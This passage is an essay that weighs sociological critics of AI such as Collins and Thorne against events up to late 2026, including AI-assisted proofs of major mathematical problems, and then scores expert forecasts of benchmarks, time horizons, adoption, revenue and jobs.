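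Suchman argued that a machine with so little access to its users' situation could not notice and correct a misunderstanding. She gave no date and did not claim that machines could never do better. Much of the limit she described has gone since late 2024, when OpenAI began letting people share live video with ChatGPT while talking to it. AI agents have also become more like the canoeist. They try a step, read the error message and change course, although the agents in the CRUX research tests abandoned good ideas too soon. Suchman's argument has held up better than Dreyfus's because she identified a fault that engineers could fix.

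### Collins on living in a society

Collins made the most detailed predictions of the three and has revised them in public for more than thirty years. He studies tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully put into words. He thinks the most important kind belongs to groups, and that people acquire it through socialisation, which means living among those who already have it.

Collins's 1990 book *Artificial Experts* used a pocket calculator as an example, and *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics* (Collins 2021) repeats it. Someone 69 inches tall who multiplies by 2.54 gets a height of 175.26 centimetres. Nobody's height is that exact, because it changes with every breath, so the person reads the answer as 175 without thinking. Collins calls this repair. People constantly repair the output of machines, then credit the machines with being good at arithmetic. A calculator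 can't take into account that people round heights, but current chatbots can when the question is clearly about someone's height.

In 1998 Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguished actions that can be done with the same movement every time from actions that have to change with the situation. A soldier's salute is the first kind, and a machine can copy it. A greeting is the second kind, because the same words in the wrong place might come across as a joke or an insult. Collins and Kusch thought that only someone who understood the society could do the second kind properly.

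Harry Collins's 2018 book, *Artifictional Intelligence*, ranked machines on six levels. He placed assistants such as Siri and Alexa at the top of level II, which covers machines that are useful because people repair their output. A level III machine would repair people's broken or incomplete speech as well as people do. It could therefore pass a demanding Turing test, in which a skilled judge tries to tell it from a hidden person through conversation alone.

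In one of his test cases, a machine must translate "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small" into French. To choose the right pronoun, the machine has to know that "it" means the suitcase, which is feminine in French. Grammar doesn't settle this, though anyone who has packed a suitcase would know. If the last word were "big", "it" would mean the trophy, which is masculine.

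In a 2016 competition on similar sentences, the best program got 58% right. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told Collins that by September 2020 machines were getting about 90% right, while people got nearly all of them right. Collins answered that this made no difference to his argument, because machines still failed on many similar problems and the improvement looked like a set of patches. He was right about the remaining failures, but "many similar problems" can't serve as a forecast because it doesn't specify which success would count against him.

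The demanding Turing test is a better target, and Collins said he would be delighted to see a machine pass it. In his 2021 article he called the summit "a long, long, climb away". In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute text conversations in which judges had to tell a person from a model. The judges picked GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, as the human 73% of the time. Collins could fairly object that these judges were not experts at setting traps. But he had also suggested that a level III chess machine would chat about the coronavirus before making its first move, and chatbots have had no trouble with small talk since about 2022.

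### Why language models did better

By 2024 Collins had a sociological explanation of why language models worked. Earlier AI researchers had tried to describe social knowledge from the outside, as rules. Neural networks instead absorb patterns from what people write, and can learn new ones as a society changes. Collins thinks this is closer to socialisation than anything earlier in AI.

Collins's own work had given him some reason to expect this. He spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. He never did their experiments, but he learned enough by talking with them to pass twice as one of them in tests where a judge questioned him. He calls this interactional expertise, and argues that language contains much of the practical knowledge of the people who speak it.

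Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that human language depends on speakers who intend to communicate and who model each other's minds. The literary scholar Ted Underwood replied in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* (2023) that the success of language models supports theories in which meaning is collective. He found it ironic that humanists trained in such theories were siding with the critics of language models.

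Collins still thought language models lacked an early upbringing. Children first learn speech and morality in a small family that calls things by the same names every day, and school and professional training come later. Collins speculated that children also learn the idea of truth in the family. A language model starts partway through the school stage and learns only from the internet. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books, but one did not exist and two were other people's books with altered titles. He concluded that a model would probably need something like a childhood to acquire a human moral sense, and he regarded companies' training on human ratings as a late substitute.

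When a referee objected that a newer version of ChatGPT had not repeated the mistakes about his books, Collins replied that critics should act as a "red team", arguing that machines will never do a certain thing without a particular ingredient. If they are wrong, everyone learns something. This is a sensible way to do research, but it makes his record hard to score. When a machine succeeds, Collins can conclude either that the ingredient was unnecessary or that the machine must have acquired some of it. He drew the second conclusion about language models. To turn his view into a forecast, he would need to measure a machine's socialisation separately from its success.

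### A goat after the apocalypse

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) tried to show that models only seem to be getting cleverer. In their view, people solve a new problem and write about it, and models then absorb the answer.

Their example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a switch. The contestant should accept, because the first choice had a one-third chance of being right and the remaining box now has a two-thirds chance.

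In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. About a year later, models answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suspect that the models had learned from online discussion of Fraser's puzzle, or that OpenAI had inserted a correction.

In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tried a version of the Monty Hall problem that nobody had discussed, in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching. Collins and Thorne then put the question to people and kept ten of the fourteen replies. All ten considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which would reverse the advice.

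| Final choice | Chance of a car | Chance of a goat |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with box A | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Switch to box B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Take the open box C, if the rules allow it | 0 | 1 |

The difference is too large to be luck. Even if all four discarded replies counted as failures to think of the goat, 10 of 14 people would have thought of it and none of the 20 models. If people and models had been equally likely to do so, a split that favoured people this strongly would happen less than once in 100,000 trials. (The models were not really independent, though, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Google's Gemini.)

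A more serious problem with the comparison is that Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people first, but gave the models only the new question. Someone who has just heard the standard answer and then gets the same question with an apocalypse added will naturally wonder why the apocalypse is there, so the experiment may partly have measured the effect of that hint.

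Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the question differently "in a year or two" once people had discussed the paper. That is a clear forecast, but even if it came true, it wouldn't show that their explanation is right, because better reasoning would also let models succeed. A better test would use new puzzles of the same kind each year and keep them unpublished. If Collins and Thorne are right, models should keep failing them.

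Collins and Thorne report one result that counts against their argument. After ChatGPT had learned to handle the glass doors, Collins tried opaque doors and had the goats defecate on the way into their boxes. ChatGPT handled this version perfectly, and he and Thorne admit they don't know how. They also accept that better training and larger models can improve performance. Their narrower claim, that some apparent gains come from people publishing the answers, is quite plausible.

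### Fringe physics

The paper also makes a larger claim about science. Collins had once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. They all decided not to follow it up. Collins worked out eight reasons from their answers and his own knowledge of the field. For example, they had never heard of the journal or the author, the style seemed wrong, and they considered attacks on relativity out of date.

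Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements by talking in small groups that outsiders can't join. New ideas also begin there, before anyone writes them down. When one type of laser was new, for example, builders who worked from circuit diagrams put a heavy component on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had seen a working laser mounted the component above the electrode, which shortened a wire. The reason the wire's length mattered became common knowledge only later.

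So a model that learns from text should do well on settled science and badly at the frontier. Collins and Thorne accept that models can match PhD students at searching the literature, but "not at the original thought element of the task". They make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, such as molecular biology, in which researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles.

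They describe no test in which a model had to judge a fringe paper. A model might do better than they expect, because several of the eight reasons depend on facts it can look up, such as an author's publications, a journal's standing and who cites whom. The laser is stronger evidence for their view, since for a time the knowledge existed only in people's workshops.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a hard test of the claim that original work depends on closed conversations among experts. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra. According to Smithsonian's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, a colleague had suggested the problem, and the model worked on it during the World Cup final.

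The next result involved less expert guidance. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a function called zeta equals zero. If all these zeros lie where Riemann expected, apart from some well-understood exceptions, mathematicians can count prime numbers about as precisely as possible. In August, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new result about the zeros. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) records how one agent worked for three and a half hours without the internet. Another copy of Claude had given it an idea. The agent found that the idea led nowhere, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. The resulting paper lists Claude (2026) as its author and credits an engineer, Jarred Sumner, with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

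In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. Its computer-checked proof showed that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result that needs no outside force. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

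Experts still mattered in some of this work. Buckmaster credits the basic strategy for Navier–Stokes to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. He also says OpenAI took up the forced problem after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, word from a closed group did help, by showing OpenAI where to look. Alpöge had prepared for the Riemann hypothesis since his student days, and by his account he guided Claude to a promising approach before it far outpaced him. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) thinks Alpöge's success must reflect both skill with AI and better models with more computing power, but doesn't know how much each contributed.

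Other results needed much less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who noted that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. A single prompt can't convey much of what a group of experts knows but has never written down.

The events of 2026 therefore contradict Collins and Thorne's general claim about original thought. The Riemann proof does support a weaker version, since one number theorist said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, and much of that must have begun as talk among specialists. But by 2026 enough of it was in print for a model to help prove something the specialists could not.

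### Fixed standards of success

Collins and Thorne could reply that mathematics is a special case because everyone agrees on what counts as success. Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day, after confirming four things:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics.
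- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Only the first depends mainly on expert judgement. Kakaes expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it. Collins found the opposite order in physics, where experts reach agreement by arguing. Mathematicians will still need to talk through the proof. Written versions run to more than 250,000 pages, and Persiflage tells students that the goal is to understand rather than to be first.

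A 940-page draft by another mathematician who also hoped to prove the hypothesis appeared on the same day. Persiflage had doubted this mathematician's earlier claims because of rumours going back to about 2017, much as the physicists had doubted the fringe paper. But readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, without needing to know the rumours.

Machines can do much more when a reliable checker tests their answers. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt. In 10,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of at least one success, which a perfect checker will identify. If the only check is a referee who wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts, the referee will pass about 100 bad proofs for every good one, so an accepted proof is almost certainly wrong. Repeated attempts therefore help much less in fields without a good check.

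The reply about fixed standards is therefore good, but it concedes a lot. Collins and Thorne define hypernormal science as science that needs time and money but no creativity. The Riemann hypothesis had fixed standards of success for 167 years, yet nobody considered it a set puzzle. If Collins and Thorne count it as hypernormal because a machine helped to solve it, their rule can't predict which fields machines will enter next.

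The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. That last part may not follow, since a test of an AI system can take weeks of training and still give an ambiguous result. But he and Collins could agree that it matters how well a field can check its results.

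People also have to create these standards. The dispute over the VIPER chip arose because engineers, customers and theoreticians disagreed about what counted as proof. By 2026 mathematicians had a shared library, several independent checkers and a list of questions to ask that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before Alpöge's announcement. Without that work, they could hardly have settled the matter in a day.

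### Models as social technologies

Collins places the intelligence in people rather than in the models. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) develop a similar idea in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, comparing large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use what others know. A market price, for example, compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. It leaves out most of the detail, but a buyer can act on it without knowing how anyone makes the product. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on millions of earlier letter writers and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

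This usefully describes where much of a model's ability comes from. It also raises good questions about who profits from other people's writing and whether models will make culture more uniform. Farrell and colleagues suggest that past institutions such as libel law and deposit insurance could help people think about how to govern the technology.

They also write that large models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents" and predict that "scaling will not change this". Intelligent agents, in their sense, are humans and other animals that act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and set new goals. They accept that an artificial system might do all this one day.

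The August result counts against part of this. The agent acted, discovered that its first idea was empty and changed its approach, although only in mathematics and with an overall goal that people had chosen. Farrell and colleagues could answer that scaling alone did not produce the agent, because it was a system built around a model and trained in further ways. That would defend their sentence about scaling, but it would not help someone who relied on their article to predict what AI companies' products would do in 2026.

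The comparison with markets doesn't imply a low limit on AI's capabilities either. A market has no goals of its own, yet it can coordinate production that no planner could work out. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that hopes for AGI rest on myths at least twenty years older than language models. That history may be accurate, but it doesn't rule out AGI.

### Did social theory miss its chance?

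If sociologists understood that knowledge is collective, it is odd that they had so little influence on machines that learn from collective writing. Agirdag, in *How social theory missed a Copernican moment with large language models*, a 2026 commentary, argues that social theory had relevant ideas but rarely took part in designing the models. He gives three cases:

- Actor-network theory treats objects as participants in social life alongside people, so it had already considered how a machine might act.
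- Educational theory had long studied attention, which is also the name of the Transformer's method of weighing how words relate to one another.
- The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described society as communications that respond to earlier communications, much as a model produces text from text.

Agirdag doesn't claim that these theories were blueprints. He partly blames the way companies and benchmarks reward some kinds of knowledge over others, and notes that social theory has had more influence on AI ethics and governance. He recommends that social theorists and engineers work on shared problems and train people in both fields.

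Some of the parallels are easier to see in hindsight. An engineer who read about attention in the classroom in 2015 would not have learned how to compute it. Social theorists also gave conflicting advice. Collins calls actor-network theory a notorious example of treating machines as social beings when they are not. Agirdag would have a stronger case if he could show that one of these theories favoured a particular design before engineers tried it.

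Collins is a partial exception to Agirdag's complaint. He spent a month at Xerox's research centre, wrote a small program and won a prize at a computing conference. He was also right that machines needed social knowledge, since the models that finally handled language well were those trained on the most human writing. Yet shortly before progress sped up, he still expected it to take a very long time. Engaging with engineers may not have been enough, because his theory gave him no way to estimate how much social knowledge a given amount of text contains.

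### From people to machines

Dreyfus, Suchman and Collins disagree about a good deal, but the strongest version of their shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. Competence depends on social knowledge that nobody can fully write down as rules.
2. People acquire this knowledge by living in a society.
3. Machines do not live in a society.
4. Therefore machines cannot acquire enough of it.

The first step has held up very well. Programmers spent decades writing rules for language and common sense, and models that learned from human writing outperformed those rules. The second step is true of people, but the conclusion follows only if there is no other way to acquire the knowledge. Collins's own career suggested another way, because he had learned to talk like a physicist without doing physics. A machine might similarly learn a good deal from text without living among people.

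Machines can also learn things that no society has taught them. DeepMind's AlphaZero became a better chess player than any human by playing millions of games against itself, using only the rules to determine who had won. Proof checkers and software tests can provide similar feedback on whether a proof or program is correct. Collins and Thorne's explanation, that models improve because people publish the answers, doesn't account for this kind of learning.

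The conclusion also depends on how much social knowledge is "enough", which none of the critics measured. Translating the sentence about the suitcase takes a little, which models had mostly acquired by 2020. Deciding which unknown physicist deserves a hearing takes much more, some of which experts may never write down. The critics were right that such knowledge matters, but a forecaster also needs to know how much of it a particular task requires and how soon a machine will have it.

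## How accurate were forecasts for 2025 and 2026?

Dreyfus and Collins named things machines couldn't do, but rarely gave dates. Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 usually gave both a capability and a date, often as a score on a particular test by the end of a given year. AI has reached many of those scores, and some of the deadlines have passed, so anyone can check those forecasts.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many of these forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and encourages people to work on AI risk. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks almost everyone, including him, underestimated AI progress since then. He has an interest in that conclusion, but most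 of his figures come from other people's surveys.

### The expert panel

The most systematic of these surveys is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run about once a month since June 2025. It began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, most of whom earned that title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

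One of the first questions was about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a PhD student in mathematics several days. The best AI score was then 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The timing score used above for older forecasts is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait. The experts' score here is about 0.2 at most.

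Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists expected but still far too low. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. When progress sped up in 2024, he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. He also misjudged what a small rise in a low score means.

That second mistake is easier to see in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of problems solved. On the S-shaped curves that forecasters fit to benchmarks, steady progress adds equal amounts of log-odds. Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71, nearly as much as going from 10% to 20% (0.81) and much more than going from 10% to 12% (0.20). Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points next time will underestimate progress.

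Even on the right scale, the forecaster has to choose a starting point. The best FrontierMath score was 2% in late 2024, until OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24% that December. Extending a line from 2% through the score at the end of 2025 gives about 91% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. Starting from 24% gives only 55%, so the forecast depends on whether the forecaster counts a jump like o3's as part of the trend.

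Forecasts about programming were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the standard error of such a score is about 12 percentage points. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. With so few problems, these scores give only a rough idea of how much the experts underestimated progress.

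### Time horizons

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. This is shorter than the usual 50% horizon because the model has to succeed more often. When the survey opened, the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year.

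The experts' longer forecast is stranger. They gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037. The experts' median forecasts imply that the horizon would double about every seven months as it rose from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 2026, then only every 39 months as it rose to eight hours by the end of 2030. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert held both views. Progress could slow that much, but the experts would need a reason to expect the slowdown to start almost immediately.

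People who follow AI closely also underestimated its progress. The blog Planned Obsolescence, where Ajeya Cotra writes about AI forecasting, published predictions for 2026 in mid-January. According to the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecast for the 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

### A famous problem by 2054

The largest error was about mathematics. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences responded to a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Their median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

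OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 21 months after the survey. The surveyed researchers had predicted a wait of roughly 30 years, so their timing score (the actual wait divided by the predicted wait) is 0.06. Simon and Newell's much-ridiculed forecast that a computer would prove an important theorem within ten years scores 6.9 on the least generous reading. The surveyed researchers were therefore wrong by a larger factor than Simon and Newell, and they expected progress too late rather than too soon.

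The median date had also moved in the wrong direction, to about four years later, after a year of rapid progress in language models. In the previous survey, summarised in VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers expected such a solution in 27 years, around 2050.

LEAP's experts did better in 2025, when the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%. Todd gave only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Much like Collins and Thorne, he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

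### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The 421 people who gave forecasts to AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, predicted benchmark scores for 2025 quite accurately. They were mostly readers of its newsletter and its posts on X, and most were early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

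| Question for the end of 2025 | Best result before the survey | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
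| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These results are good, but they cover only one year, and models that improve on one benchmark tend to improve on the others. Forecasters who always expect fast progress will look skilled in a year when progress is fast. The survey also showed little difference in accuracy between those who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later.

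Some of the larger errors came from reasoning about companies' incentives. Several forecasters thought developers would hesitate to publish high Cybench scores, because the scores would suggest that their models could help attackers, but published scores rose faster than forecast. Some expected SWE-bench scores to rise especially fast because companies trained their models to do well on the benchmark, but this forecast was too high. The forecasters were probably right about the incentives, but they had no good way to estimate how much those incentives would affect scores.

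Forecasters had a mixed record on OpenAI's risk ratings. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, so a fourth forecast, on that category, can't be scored.

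### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over more and more of AI research, then advancing from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, their preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to 75%.

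At 65% of the scenario's pace, the advance to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, counting from April 2025, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and staff to slow, so their adjusted estimate in February was mid-2028 to mid-2030. That estimate still depends on AI speeding up AI research about as the scenario describes, which events in 2025 could hardly test.

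Several predictions were too fast:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company in the scenario.
- AI sped up AI research less than expected, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much it was already helping in early 2025.
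- Total computing power grew roughly on schedule, but the authors doubt that any company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5.

The authors' verdict also depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%, while treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower figures, even though the higher ones would make their scenario look more accurate.

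One of the forecast's graphs mistakenly showed coding time horizons rising faster than the underlying model implied. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the intended curve, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published one. It is fair to defend the model as right and also fair to criticize the published forecast as too fast, but the criticism is stronger because a forecast should be judged as readers received it.

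*AI 2027* overall predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was more accurate than most forecasts. Todd notes that it described the most likely path (the mode) rather than the median. The two can differ a lot, because AI could arrive decades later than the most likely date but not decades earlier.

### From invention to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the CRUX tests, published a very different forecast the same month. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, like electricity, even if its capabilities improve quickly. They explicitly reject technological determinism. Their argument divides progress into stages, each with its own speed limit:

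- Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns the methods into products that people can use.
- Adoption is the decision by a person or company to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider spread of that use through the economy, which requires changes to jobs, rules and organisations.

A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why innovation can be slow. The medical software company Epic sold the tool, which did well in the company's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in an outside evaluation. One problem was that its inputs included antibiotic prescriptions, so it sometimes "predicted" sepsis after a doctor had already begun treating it. Developers often discover such faults only when people use a product, and they can't safely rush that process where mistakes can kill.

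Suppose a new method takes two years to invent, two years to turn into a reliable product, and ten years to spread through an industry. Making invention twice as fast shortens the total from 14 years to 13. The saving would be larger if faster invention also shortened the later stages, for example because AI agents can use existing software without anyone redesigning it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster on the LEAP panel similarly compares AI capabilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, as companies deal with "regulation after regulation".

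The thesis is hard to score. Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as their median expectation but give no probabilities, and a prediction about decades can't be proven wrong in 18 months. They also don't accept weak AI progress as support for it. When some readers took GPT-5's disappointing release as confirmation, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they might not have understood the thesis. By the same reasoning, the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute it, so the evidence has to come from what people do with AI.

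### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known failed prediction about AI and work in 2016, when he said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, Bolt (2026) reports that Hinton now admits he was wrong about the job, and uses the case to argue against pessimism about AI in general.

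Hospitals still want radiologists. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions, and that average pay had risen by about 48% since 2015. She also cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work instantly, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many patients (1/0.64), so a hospital would need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than about 56%.

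Hinton's forecast made a claim about jobs that didn't follow from its claim about capability. AI systems match specialists on some kinds of scan, but hospitals also need someone to talk to doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well but Bolt's much less, because evidence from one profession can't show what will happen to the others, let alone whether advanced AI is dangerous.

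### Use, profits and jobs

By late 2026, AI use was common but usually not daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported that a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau surveys. Among computing and publishing companies, the share was above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

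Profits have changed less than AI use. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This fits the idea that companies must reorganise before they gain much, just as factory owners gained little when they bought one big electric motor and kept their old layout. But the survey result would be the same if AI weren't very useful to most companies.

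LEAP asked a more precise question, about the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the actual figure was 5.7%. They underestimated the level of use but probably overestimated its growth. The survey had shown them a starting value of 2%, so they expected use to double. Economists later revised their estimate for November 2024 to about 4.1%, which means that use probably grew about 1.4-fold.

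The evidence on jobs is more worrying but harder to interpret. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The main cause was a lack of hiring rather than layoffs.

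The researchers name AI as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic probably explain part of the fall, since it began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when AI had changed little at most companies. The figure of 1.5 million comes from extending a trend, and it would change with a different starting year. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or total employment by now, and he thinks they were right. AI could still have made it noticeably harder for young graduates to find office work.

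### Revenue and users

If capability had raced ahead while use crawled, it would be easy to say that forecasters should trust trends for the first and STS for the second. AI companies' revenue doesn't fit this. The AI Digest forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is the current monthly rate multiplied by twelve.)

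Epoch AI found that an outdated starting figure explains part of the error. The survey gave $4.7 billion, but revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion. So people who expected unusually fast progress in AI still expected sales to grow much more slowly than they did.

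Revenue forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* projected only $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion.

Later revisions make these figures less certain. News reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. In October, Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* said this figure included an upward adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. OpenAI's own rate was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fortune cited.

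A rough correction does not change the conclusion. Reducing Anthropic's $65 billion in the same proportion as OpenAI's figure gives about $46 billion. The two companies' total would then be about $96 billion, still more than the superforecasters expected, and Anthropic would still be above the forecast in *AI 2027*. The true correction depends on how much Anthropic sells through partners, and could be larger. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 now looks far too high.

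The number of users also grew quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, more than 800 million in October 2025, and 1.2 billion in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Growth slowed in the last year, as it must for a product with so many users, but few earlier technologies reached a billion people this fast.

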